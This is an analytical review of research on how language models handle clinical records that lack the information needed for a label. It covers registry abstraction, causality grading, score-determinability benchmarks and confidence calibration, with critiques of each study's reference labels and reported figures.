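Hospitals that contribute to disease registries employ abstractors to read records and fill in standard forms. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry abstraction*, gave this work to two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 for the harder questions and Haiku 3.5 for the easier ones. They prompted the models to answer when confident and decline otherwise. The main test used 25 patients and 232 questions from a US registry of heart catheter procedures.

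They declined to answer 43 of 4,214 times (1%) and answered wrongly about 380 times (9%). The table shows the average accuracy for questions with at least 20 answers. Matheson and colleagues report how often answers were declined for only the easiest and hardest question types.

| Question type | Questions | Accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication given or event occurred | 62 | 96.1% | 0.2% |
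| Condition present or absent | 41 | 94.9% | – |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | – |
| Laboratory and other measurements | 10 | 90.1% | – |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | – |
| Time of an event | 4 | 62.0% | 4.9% |

The models declined more often on harder questions, but not nearly often enough. The hardest question asked why the patient had come to the catheter laboratory. The models answered it for all 25 patients and were right for three. They also gave an arrival time for all 25 and were right for five.

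However, a not-evaluable label would have been wrong for most of these questions. Two human abstractors answered every question independently and agreed about 98% of the time, so the records usually determined an answer. Even when documents gave conflicting arrival times, the abstractors could settle on one. The models failed to recognise that they were likely to be wrong, which is different from overlooking a gap in the record. Matheson and colleagues do not report how many of the reference answers were "not documented", so we can't tell from their results how well the models recognised gaps.

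A small pilot with three patients came closer to answering that question. The model listed every document that might contain an answer, then judged whether it could answer from each one. For questions about medical history, it found an average of 89 candidate documents and judged 42% of them usable. So the same models that almost never declined a registry question often rejected individual documents. Matheson and colleagues do not report whether humans agreed with those rejections.

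Carta Healthcare conducted the study. Two of the four authors work for the company, and the other two advise it. Its abstractors also produced the reference answers that the models fell short of.

### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

The WHO-UMC scale has two labels for reports that experts cannot place on its ladder from "certain" to "unlikely". Kim tested four models on 337 pairs of a drug and a reaction from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events. The results for the two labels are as follows:

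- **Unassessable/unclassifiable.** The experts gave this label to one pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest accuracy, labelled it correctly in all five runs and never used the label for any other pair. Its recall and precision were both 100%, but they rest on a single case.
- **Conditional/unclassified.** The experts gave this label to no pairs, so nobody can calculate a recall for it. Gemini never used it either.

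The selection of reports helps explain why the labels were so rare. The study included only reports with complete start and end dates for every drug. Reports without dates are among the most likely to be unassessable, so this requirement removed many of the cases the "unassessable" label is meant for. The input also consisted of fixed database fields, such as the patient's age, the dates and what happened when the patient stopped the drug. These fields would not normally show that a laboratory result was pending, which is what separates "conditional" from "unassessable".

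The study is more informative about the label "possible", which allows for some missing information. In 195 assessments of pairs that the experts had labelled "possible", Gemini chose that label only 54 times. It chose "unlikely" 79 times and "probable" 62 times. Gemini was correct not to label any of these pairs not evaluable, but it often made a firmer judgment than the experts did.

### Why people dispute the reference labels

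Which records count as "insufficient" depends on how the annotators treat information that a record doesn't mention. He, Gao and colleagues' instructions for the TrialGPT pairs allow a model to infer that a condition is absent if a doctor would normally have recorded it. Under the MIMIC instructions, any default rule in the question itself applies instead. The same record could therefore be labelled "not met" in one set and "insufficient" in the other, so recall is not comparable between them.

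The policy could reverse the ranking of the two models. If the MIMIC-III annotators had used a closed reading and labelled all 142 unanswered questions "not met", Qwen's 107 or so "not met" labels would be right, and its accuracy would rise from 56% to about 85%. JEV's would fall from 76% to about 67%. Qwen still did worse at the task it received, because it was instructed to treat missing information as "insufficient". But a hospital that wants a closed reading should not choose between these models on the published scores.

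Other disputes each concern a single case. One TrialGPT pair matched an older patient with an exclusion criterion about reproduction. The reference label was "not applicable", and both models answered "not met". Both labels are defensible, and neither would exclude the patient. In another case, a scan had raised an unconfirmed suspicion of cancer. The reference label was "insufficient", but the correct label depends on whether the criterion requires a confirmed diagnosis.

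The labelling process can also favour a particular model. The physicians who labelled TrialGPT's pairs also rated GPT-4's explanations for them, so those explanations may have influenced the labels. On 774 of those pairs, the much newer Qwen Flash reached 75% and JEV 73%, well below GPT-4's 87.3% on the full set. This is only a hint that the labels favour GPT-4, because the prompts and the types of model differ.

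Experts who start with the same written definitions may still need to negotiate. In Kim's first trial run, the three experts missed their target of a kappa of at least 0.50 and no case on which all three disagreed. They discussed their differences and reached 0.64 on a second set of cases, then 0.76 in the main study. Their labels reflect both the definitions and what they agreed in that discussion, and another group might have agreed on something else.

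Some studies don't measure agreement between annotators. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), a medical student labelled 180 notes from one hospital and a radiology resident labelled 200 from another, with a senior radiologist checking samples. Peptic ulcer disease was labelled present in 4.4% of the student's notes and 23.5% of the resident's. The patients and the types of note differed, which may explain the gap, but the resident may also have needed less evidence to call a condition present. The student and the resident labelled no notes in common, so it isn't possible to tell whether their standards differed.

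### The same records with and without the label

The most direct way to measure the effect of a not-evaluable label would be to give a model the same real records twice, once with the label and once without it. No published study seems to have done this. Several come close:

- Murin used real discharge summaries but merged two labels after the model had answered.
- Vera Zúñiga set out to test whether "present", "absent" and "unknown" lead to fewer errors than a yes-or-no schema, but with simulated patients.
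- *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) scores a trained classifier with and without a class for conditions that a note doesn't mention. Accuracy is lower without it, probably because those cases are common and easy. The comparison changes how the classifier is scored, not whether a general-purpose model may decline to choose.
- Mukherjee and colleagues ran only the half without the label. They asked 46 models whether each of 380 real notes showed each of 29 conditions, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers.

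Some models in that last study sometimes gave neither of the two permitted answers. One early Qwen model produced no usable answer for 65% of the questions. Its F1 score was 58.7% when the researchers left those questions out and 5.4% when they counted them as errors. Some of the unusable replies may have been reasonable statements that the note did not contain the answer, but the published results do not separate these from blank or garbled output.

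Part of the missing comparison can be worked out without an experiment. If He, Gao and colleagues had removed "insufficient" from the MIMIC-III label list, both models would have been wrong on all 142 questions that the notes did not answer. With the label, JEV got 80 of them right and Qwen got 14. By labelling answerable questions "insufficient", JEV lost at most 10 correct answers and Qwen at most 2. If the models' other answers would have been the same without the label, it raised the accuracy of both.

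On MIMIC-IV, the same calculation gives a gain of 29 and a loss of up to 34 for JEV, and a gain of 25 and a loss of up to 24 for Qwen. A not-evaluable label may therefore leave accuracy unchanged or slightly reduce it when nearly every record contains the answer, but it would still prevent most of the premature judgments.

Only an experiment can show whether the other answers stay the same. In Guo and colleagues' exam questions, adding "I don't know" changed how often models chose a wrong answer, even when they rarely chose the new option. A research team could start with the 380 notes that Mukherjee and colleagues used. Two annotators would sort the "no" labels into conditions that the note records as absent and conditions that it doesn't mention. Each model would then classify every note, first choosing from two labels and then from three. Repeating each run several times would separate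 the effect of the third label from the kind of random variation that changed 9% of Qwen's answers.

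## When missing information changes the classification

A record can be missing a fact and still contain enough information to determine the label, as in the RECIST guideline's example of the unmeasured third lesion. Missing information matters only if it could change the label. A model that answers "not evaluable" whenever something is missing will therefore abstain too often, while one that ignores what the missing fact could be will classify records prematurely.

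Clinical scoring systems make the effect of missing information easy to study because they assign labels by a fixed rule. Each finding is worth a set number of points, and the label depends on whether the total reaches a threshold.

### The lowest and highest possible score

Let S_min be the total score if every missing item had its lowest possible value, and S_max the total if every missing item had its highest. If T is the threshold, the label is

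- determinable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T
- undeterminable if S_min < T ≤ S_max

In other words, the label is determinable when the lowest and highest possible scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

Emergency doctors use the HEART score to sort patients with chest pain by risk. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. With two thresholds, every possible total must fall in the same band. Vera Zúñiga gives two examples in which only the troponin result is missing:

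| Documented points | Points for troponin | Possible totals | Risk | Determinable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate | No |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Low | Yes |

The man with chest pressure is a harder case. He is 58 (1 point), his ECG was normal (0 points), and hypertension gives him at least one risk factor (1 point). If a doctor rates his history as highly suspicious (2 points), he has 4 points. His troponin could add up to 2 more. Three or more risk factors, or known arterial disease, would add another 1, and the note doesn't mention smoking or family history. His total is therefore between 4 and 7, so his risk could be moderate or high.

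Whether his smoking matters depends on his troponin. If his troponin is no more than three times the normal limit, his total cannot exceed 6, and his smoking status is not needed. If it is higher, his total is 6 or 7, and his risk factors determine the label. Findings from his calves are not needed in either case because HEART does not use them.

A record with more facts is not necessarily closer to a label. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CHADS2, a score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, and so is high risk even if the other three items are missing. A record showing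 hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes covers three of the five items, but without the patient's age and stroke history the total could be anything from 1 to 4.

This test is strict because it counts every possible value, however unlikely. It also assumes the documented facts are correct. It can be too strict when two missing items depend on each other, because the combination that produces S_max may be impossible.

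### How well models recognise determinable cases

Watanabe and colleagues built ClinDet-Bench to find out whether models apply this test without being told to. It covers 16 scoring systems, with cases that are complete, incomplete but determinable, or undeterminable. Eight models labelled the cases "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine" under three prompts. The basic prompt requested only a label, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The cautious prompt also included an instruction to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and a claim that its writer would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

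The February 2026 version had 94 cases, and the version published in July had 188. The table shows accuracy in the larger version for six of the models.

| Model | Complete, basic prompt | Determinable, basic | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, basic | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 83% | 9% | 30% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 97% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 77% | 58% | 58% |
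| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 74% | 64% | 75% |

All of these models were nearly perfect on complete cases, so they could apply the scores. When missing information made the classification impossible to determine, GPT-5.2 with the basic prompt still classified the case nine times out of ten.

The cautious prompt looked more effective in February than in July. In February, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on undeterminable cases from 11% to 57% (16 of 28). In July, the model answered 30% correctly (17 of 56). Gemini 3 Pro's gain fell from 24 percentage points to 7. Each model answered each case only once per prompt, and outputs vary randomly, so small differences in these figures mean little.

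Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstentions. Their evidence is a *Spearman correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when models that rank high on one measure tend to rank low on the other. The correlation between accuracy on determinable cases and accuracy on undeterminable cases was −0.45 in February. In July it was −0.35, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.097). Both calculations treat the three results from each model as independent, which they are not.

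With the cautious prompt, some models did better on undeterminable cases but worse on determinable ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gained 11 points on the first and lost 9 on the second. This trade-off is not inevitable, since Gemini 3 Pro gained 7 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8 on undeterminable cases without losing any on determinable ones.

The models were poor at checking their own work. In a separate session, each model saw a case with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct. With the basic prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had answered 36 of 60 undeterminable cases correctly. It rejected 14 of its 60 answers, and 12 of those 14 were correct. GPT-5.2 had answered only 5 of 56 correctly and rejected 3 of those 5. Keeping only the answers a model endorsed would have removed many correct abstentions and left most premature judgments in place.

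### Assuming the likely value

A physician read the models' step-by-step reasoning and sorted the errors by cause. In February, 102 of 125 errors (82%) came from *imputation*, assuming a plausible value for a missing item. In July, 186 of 245 (76%) did. Another 41 came from treating the missing information as a reason to abstain, or to choose the more severe label as a precaution. Based on the July accuracy figures, there were about 275 errors in total, so the physician's count seems to leave some out.

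In one example of imputation, a man had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and 3 or more points mean severe disease. Four of the man's items were normal and the other four were missing, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing items and noted that three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then concluded that the criterion was not met, because the known results were normal.

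Gemini identified the missing information and what would change the label, but it mistakenly based its answer on what was likely instead of what was possible. "Not severe" may have been a good guess about this man, and none of the three prompts defined "Unable to determine" as the answer whenever any possible value of the missing information would change the label. Some of the errors may therefore come from an unstated standard rather than weak reasoning.

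The opposite error, declining to classify when the missing information could not change the result, is harder to excuse. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition on five items, and a total of 7 or more is normal. One case description omitted muscle tone, but the other four items already added up to 7, and muscle tone could only add points. GPT-5.2 scored the four items correctly but answered "Unable to determine" because the fifth was missing.

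With the step-by-step prompt, the models recognised 59% of undeterminable cases for scores with up to five items, but only 32% for scores with more items. For determinable cases, accuracy was 80% when the threshold left a wide range of values on both sides, compared with 91% for the other scores.

### Giving the model the procedure

The July version includes a fourth prompt with three worked examples and instructions to add up the known points, calculate S_min and S_max, and compare both with the threshold. This prompt raised the accuracy of all eight models to between 88% and 98% on undeterminable cases and between 89% and 98% on determinable cases. GPT-5.2 reached 96% on undeterminable cases and 94% on determinable ones.

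Along with this improvement, accuracy on complete cases fell slightly for several models because they now sometimes abstained when nothing was missing. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these cases fell from 100% with the step-by-step prompt to 93%.

Watanabe and colleagues do not regard this as a solution. They argue that the models still fail to come up with the method themselves, that a patient or trainee may lack the expertise to write such a prompt, and that these prompts do not generalise beyond specific scoring systems. But all three worked examples use CHA2DS2-VASc, which was not among the 16 scores in the test, so the method did carry over to other scores. The need for expertise is a weaker objection for a research team labelling records, since the team has to define its labels anyway.

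### When more information looks like enough information

*When to Stop Asking* describes a design flaw in its own benchmark, ClinDet-Bench. The incomplete cases were created by deleting facts step by step, so undeterminable cases tend to contain fewer facts than determinable ones. A model could do fairly well by judging how much information a case contains, without considering whether the missing facts could change the label.

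For the new study, Watanabe and colleagues built 120 pairs of very short cases. In each pair, only one case was determinable, but both had the same number of missing items. The model had to choose the determinable case, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. They then added a relevant fact or an irrelevant sentence to one of the cases, without changing which case was determinable. These variants brought the total to 1,080 pairs.

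The table shows three of the five models' error rates on the original pairs and on pairs where something was added to the undeterminable case. The irrelevant sentence was as long as the relevant fact.

| Model | Reasoning | Original pairs | Relevant fact added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
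| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2% | 49.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.8% |

Every model did better when it generated reasoning before the answer, and GPT-5.5 got only 2 of the 120 original pairs wrong at its maximum setting. So a recent model can recognise a determinable case without being told how, at least when it has an undeterminable case for comparison.

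Without reasoning, adding one relevant fact to the undeterminable case made all three models in the table about as accurate as a coin toss. Adding an irrelevant sentence had the opposite effect, making them less likely to choose the case that contained it. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models take the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough, and call this *factor coverage bias*. With reasoning, the bias remained in four of the five models, and GPT-5.5 made too few errors to tell.

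A model could also make the same errors because it estimates the range between S_min and S_max imprecisely, without being influenced by the number of facts. Every relevant fact narrows that range, so a case that gains one comes closer to being determinable, even if it still can't be determined. The study does not separate the two explanations.

Either way, a model is likely to judge a detailed record prematurely when one decisive fact is missing. However, the cases averaged only 41 tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the bias appears when a model labels one case at a time.

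### Filling in normal values

Some systems deliberately fill in missing information. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a medical value. Its 1,047 questions cover 55 calculators. According to Vera Zúñiga, the test treats any input the note does not mention as absent or normal.

For a score in which normal findings earn no points, this convention amounts to reporting S_min as the actual score. A patient with 2 documented HEART points and no troponin result gets a total of 2 and the label "low risk". If the patient's troponin is very high, the true total is 4 and the risk is moderate. When higher scores mean higher risk, the convention can therefore understate a patient's risk but never overstate it.

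Other problems with the test make it harder to measure the effect of this convention. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recalculated the answers with a Gemini model that could search the web, run code and reply "N/A" when the note lacked a necessary input. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves, agreeing with 20% of the original answers and 74% of the new ones. These were cases where the two sets of answers differed most, so neither percentage applies to the whole test.

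*MedCalc-Bench* also supplies training data, so models can learn its errors. Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. The model trained on the recalculated answers was 13.5 percentage points more accurate on questions that physicians had answered. Another audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), lists more than 20 errors in the test's calculator programs, including missing criteria and typing errors that set part of a score to zero.

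### Letting code decide which facts matter

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, divides the work between a language model, which reads the note, and ordinary code, which applies the scoring rule. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model marks each input as present, absent or unknown. It also returns the value, a confidence and the shortest exact quotation that supports the answer.
2. Code checks that the quotation appears word for word in the note. If it does not, the input becomes unknown. Code also converts units and rejects implausible values.
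3. Code works out every score that is still possible. If they all fall in one category, the system returns that category.
4. Otherwise, the system asks a clinician about one missing input that could change the category, then returns to step 3 with the answer.

The quotation makes it harder for the model to treat missing information as a denial, because a note that never mentions coughing blood contains no denial to quote. But a model can still quote a real phrase that does not support its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the main model used for reading, still marked a missing input as absent about once in 45 cases.

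Vera Zúñiga tested the system on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators. A program generated the patients' true values and chose which inputs to leave out of the notes, omitting each with a probability of 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote the notes. In half of cases, the note did not contain enough information to determine the category. A simulated clinician answered questions from the hidden true values, except that the troponin result was not yet available in 10% of cases.

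The table compares the system with three alternatives. "Ask everything" asks about every missing input, "missing means normal" follows the *MedCalc-Bench* convention, and the agent is Claude Opus 5.5 handling the whole task itself. *Under-triage* means giving the patient a lower-risk category than the true one. Accuracy counts abstentions as errors.

| Clinician | Measure | Ask everything | Ask only what matters | Missing means normal | Agent |
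|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Ideal | Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Ideal | Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Ideal | Under-triage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Noisy | Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Noisy | Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 38.7% | 2.7% |
| Noisy | Under-triage | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.5% |

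With an ideal clinician, the system was as accurate as the "ask everything" version while asking about half as many questions. Nearly half of that version's questions could not have changed the category.

Treating missing inputs as normal was 91.2% accurate and under-triaged 8.5% of patients. Nearly all of its errors were under-triage, as expected of a method that reports the lowest possible score. It assigned a category too early in 40% of cases, but only about a fifth of those categories were wrong, because most of the synthetic patients' findings were normal. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how often the method assigned a category too early.

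In further simulations with perfect reading of the notes, the convention's accuracy fell from 96% when notes omitted 10% of the inputs to 82% when they omitted half. Asking only about missing inputs that could affect the category avoided 49% of the questions in the first case and 34% in the second, because with more gaps, more of the missing inputs can affect the category.

The 8.5% figure depends on the program having omitted normal and abnormal values equally often. Real clinicians often leave out normal findings, as the doctor did with the chest-pressure patient's calves. The convention will do less harm than in this simulation if an unmentioned finding is more likely to be normal, but it could do more if clinicians tend to omit abnormal findings that do not fit their diagnosis.

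### When the clinician doesn't know

In a second test, the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave a quarter of numerical answers only as a range. The accuracy of every method that relied on questions fell by 12 to 16 points, mostly because of abstentions. If a patient's category depends on a troponin result that the clinician does not have, the system cannot classify the patient.

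The "missing means normal" method now had the highest accuracy in the table, because it rarely required a question to the clinician and so was rarely affected when clinicians could not answer. But the categories it gave were right only 89% to 91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the methods that computed the range of possible scores. It also under-triaged 8.4% of patients.

A doctor sometimes has to act without the missing fact. For those cases, Vera Zúñiga suggests assigning the highest-risk category still possible. With the noisy clinician, this placed 10% to 13% of patients in a higher-risk category than the true one. That may be acceptable in an emergency department, but in a research table it would make the patients look sicker than they were.

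Errors in reading the note also have different consequences. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran on a laptop, missed 17% of the documented denials but marked them as unknown instead of present, so the system asked about them when they mattered. With an ideal clinician, its accuracy was 99.8%, but it asked more questions, 1.23 per case compared with 0.92 for Haiku.

Vera Zúñiga also tried having the clinician confirm extracted values if the model's confidence in them was low and they could change the category. This took 18 confirmations across the 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. Accuracy rose from 99.4% to 99.7%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

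### A single model doing the whole task

Claude Opus 5.5 did well as an agent without the divided system. It received the note and a list of inputs, and could ask questions, run the calculator, give a category or declare the case undeterminable. With an ideal clinician, it was as accurate as the divided system and answered too early in only 0.2% of cases. This is far better than GPT-5.2's performance on ClinDet-Bench, although the tasks differ and the agent could gather more information.

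On notes rewritten with abbreviations, typing errors and copied text, the agent was 99.8% accurate and the system with Haiku was 98.6% accurate, which is about 1 error compared with 8 in 559 cases. With the small Qwen model, the system reached 99.5%.

Two features of the study may have favoured the agent on these notes. Opus 5.5 is a stronger model than Haiku, and Vera Zúñiga did not test it as the reader in the divided system, so the result may reflect better reading rather than a better design. Opus 5.5 was also the judge that checked the synthetic notes against the true values. Forty-one of the 600 messy notes failed validation and dropped out. If the same judge checked these, the test excluded some of the notes that Opus 5.5 was most likely to misread.

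About one in ten of the agent's questions could not have changed the category, and with the noisy clinician the agent answered too early in 2.7% of cases. The divided system's code cannot make either mistake as long as the model has read the note correctly, and someone can inspect its calculation afterwards. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the divided system is more accurate than a capable agent.

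Both results come from synthetic notes, which are cleaner and more complete than real notes. A small comparison also suggested that Haiku scored about 3 points higher on notes written by another Claude model than on notes written by Qwen. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too high for all the methods.

### How often real case reports determine a category

Vera Zúñiga also applied five of the calculators to 584 published case reports from the training part of *MedCalc-Bench*. Only 52% contained enough information to determine a category, and the share varied greatly between calculators. The last column shows how often the category matched the benchmark's answer when the system treated missing inputs as normal.

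| Calculator | Purpose | Reports | Category determined | Match when missing means normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | Ruling out a clot in the lungs | 124 | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | Kidney function | 125 | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | Severity of pneumonia | 85 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | Likelihood of a clot in the lungs | 125 | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | Risk in chest pain | 125 | 13% | 22% |
| All | | 584 | 52% | 69% |

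PERC rules out a clot only if the patient meets all eight criteria, so a single failed criterion, such as being 50 or older, determines the result even if other information is missing. HEART has three categories and needs 11 inputs, so missing information can change the classification in more ways.

These shares may not apply to hospital notes, because doctors write case reports for publication. They also depend on which reports the test includes. In a smaller set of 100 test notes, 59% determined a category overall, but for HEART the share was 60% (12 of 20).

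Vera Zúñiga takes the 69% in the last column as evidence against treating missing inputs as normal. However, a case report has no hidden true values, so the only available comparison is with the benchmark's answers. If those answers also treat missing inputs as normal, a system that does the same should match them whenever it extracts the same facts, so many of the mismatches must have other causes. Haiku agreed with the benchmark on only 73% of the HEART inputs, and for Cockcroft-Gault the benchmark uses a different rule to select a patient's weight. The 52% is better evidence that missing inputs matter, because it does not depend on the benchmark's answers.

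### Labels that have no scoring rule

The range test works for some labels that do not involve points. A patient who fails one inclusion criterion for a trial is ineligible whatever else is missing from the record, but a researcher can confirm eligibility only by checking every criterion. For a label such as "current smoker", the missing fact is the label itself, so if the note does not mention smoking and the study does not count silence as "no", the label cannot be determined.

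Other labels depend on judgment. Experts do not add up a fixed list of items when they decide whether a drug caused a reaction or whether a patient is frail, so code cannot work out every possible outcome. Even HEART requires someone to judge how suspicious the patient's history sounds, which accounted for 2 of the man's 4 points in the earlier example.

A research team could approximate the test by writing different values for the missing fact into copies of the note and having the model label each copy. If "smokes 20 a day" and "never smoked" lead to the same label, the missing smoking history probably doesn't affect the classification. The team would need to know which facts to try and repeat each run to allow for random variation.

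Watanabe and colleagues point out that experts do not necessarily write down when they decide they have enough information, so existing records seldom show which gaps mattered. Human annotators could help by naming the missing fact that would have determined the label whenever they choose "not evaluable".

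## Confidence, calibration and selective labelling

When a label has no scoring rule, a research team can use only the model's choice of label and its stated or computed confidence.

Suppose a model must label each of 1,000 patient records "yes" or "no" for current smoking. The answer is in 700 of the records (the evaluable ones) but not in the other 300. Researchers later interview every patient, so they can compare each label with the truth.

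| Records | Number | Right | Wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluable | 700 | 665 (95%) | 35 | 0.95 |
| Silent | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 845 (84.5%) | 155 | 0.935 |

The model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy on the evaluable records but is 30 points too high on records that lack the needed information. Those records make up 30% of the cohort and produce 77% of the errors. The totals combine both groups, which makes the model look slightly overconfident on all records.

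### Measuring misplaced confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

ECE = sum over all bins of (labels in bin ÷ all labels) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 when calibration is perfect. If every label in the cohort has its group's mean confidence, and the two groups fall into separate bins, ECE is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. With ten equal-width bins, the mean confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 both fall in the top bin. ECE is still 0.09, but the bins don't show that all of the error comes from the silent records.

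The *rate of confident errors* counts only mistakes above a chosen confidence, τ:

confident error rate = wrong labels with confidence of at least τ ÷ all labels

The rate is 15.5% with τ at 0.80, where all 155 errors count. It drops to 3.5% with τ at 0.92, because the 120 errors on silent records fall just below the cut-off. Confidence is least justified for those errors, so reporting the rate at a single value of τ can be quite misleading.

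ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a model whose F1 score rose from 0.819 to 0.986 during training while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. Its ECE got worse because the model had become underconfident.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence scores useful. If the model gave every record in the cohort a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, 0.845, its ECE would be 0, but the scores could not help anyone find the errors. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images, and its average was 90.0 whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o gave high numbers with most "yes" answers and low numbers with most "no" answers, as if it had been asked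 how likely a fracture was.

How common confident errors appear also depends on the denominator. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's most serious errors came with high confidence, while its overall rate of high-confidence errors was 16.0%.

### Replacing the right answer with "insufficient information"

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to five models answering 500 Indian medical entrance exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

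The first experiment added warnings to the questions. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Mean confidence barely changed between no warning and the strongest one, falling from 0.909 to 0.895 for GPT-4o and from 0.809 to 0.798 for GPT-5. The largest drop was GPT-4o mini's, from 0.901 to 0.860.

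Tahermazandarani and colleagues read this as a failure to take in uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence, because no information was missing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed either (GPT-4o's rose from 78.4% to 80.4%). GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have worsened its calibration. The other four models were overconfident with or without a warning.

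The second experiment replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". That option counted as correct, and any other choice counted as a hallucination. Confident errors were wrong choices with a confidence above 0.8. The last column below gives confident errors as a share of all wrong choices.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option | Confident errors | Share of wrong choices that were confident |
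|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | 23% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 82.8% | – |

GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5, yet its rate of confident errors, meaning wrong choices with a confidence above 0.8, was more than twice as high. GPT-5 made more wrong choices, but fewer than a quarter of them were confident errors. A team that uses every label would do better with GPT-4o on these questions, but if it discards labels with a confidence of 0.8 or less, it would keep far fewer wrong ones with GPT-5.

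The LLaMA-3 row can't be right as printed. The hallucination rate is defined as 1 minus the abstention rate, so it should be 84.4%, but the published figure is 79.8%. The row also lists more confident errors than hallucinations, although every confident error should count as a hallucination. Perhaps 4.6% of the replies named no permitted option and were included in one count but not the other. If the hallucination rate is 84.4%, about 98% of LLaMA-3's wrong choices were confident.

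A second inconsistency affects the calibration figures. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the gap but not in ECE. For GPT-4o without a warning, the published gap is 0.125 but the ECE is 0.119. The difference is small, but the two calculations probably did not use exactly the same answers.

A bigger problem is that the new option is arguably false even though it is marked as correct. The questions stayed complete, and if one describes a patient who clearly has appendicitis, deleting "appendicitis" from the list doesn't make the information insufficient. Guo and colleagues' "I don't know" option has the same weakness. A model that picks the nearest remaining diagnosis with less confidence than usual is behaving fairly sensibly, and GPT-5 may have done this. Its mean confidence fell from 0.809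 on the unaltered questions to 0.691 in this experiment. LLaMA-3's rose from 0.908 to 0.970, which is much harder to defend.

It is also unclear what a confidence score means when a model abstains. The model might write 0.9 because it is sure that information is missing, or 0.2 because it is unsure of the diagnosis. GPT-5's ECE was 0.600, but its overall gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.499, so its accuracy must have exceeded its confidence in some bins. Correct choices of "insufficient information" with low confidence would produce that pattern.

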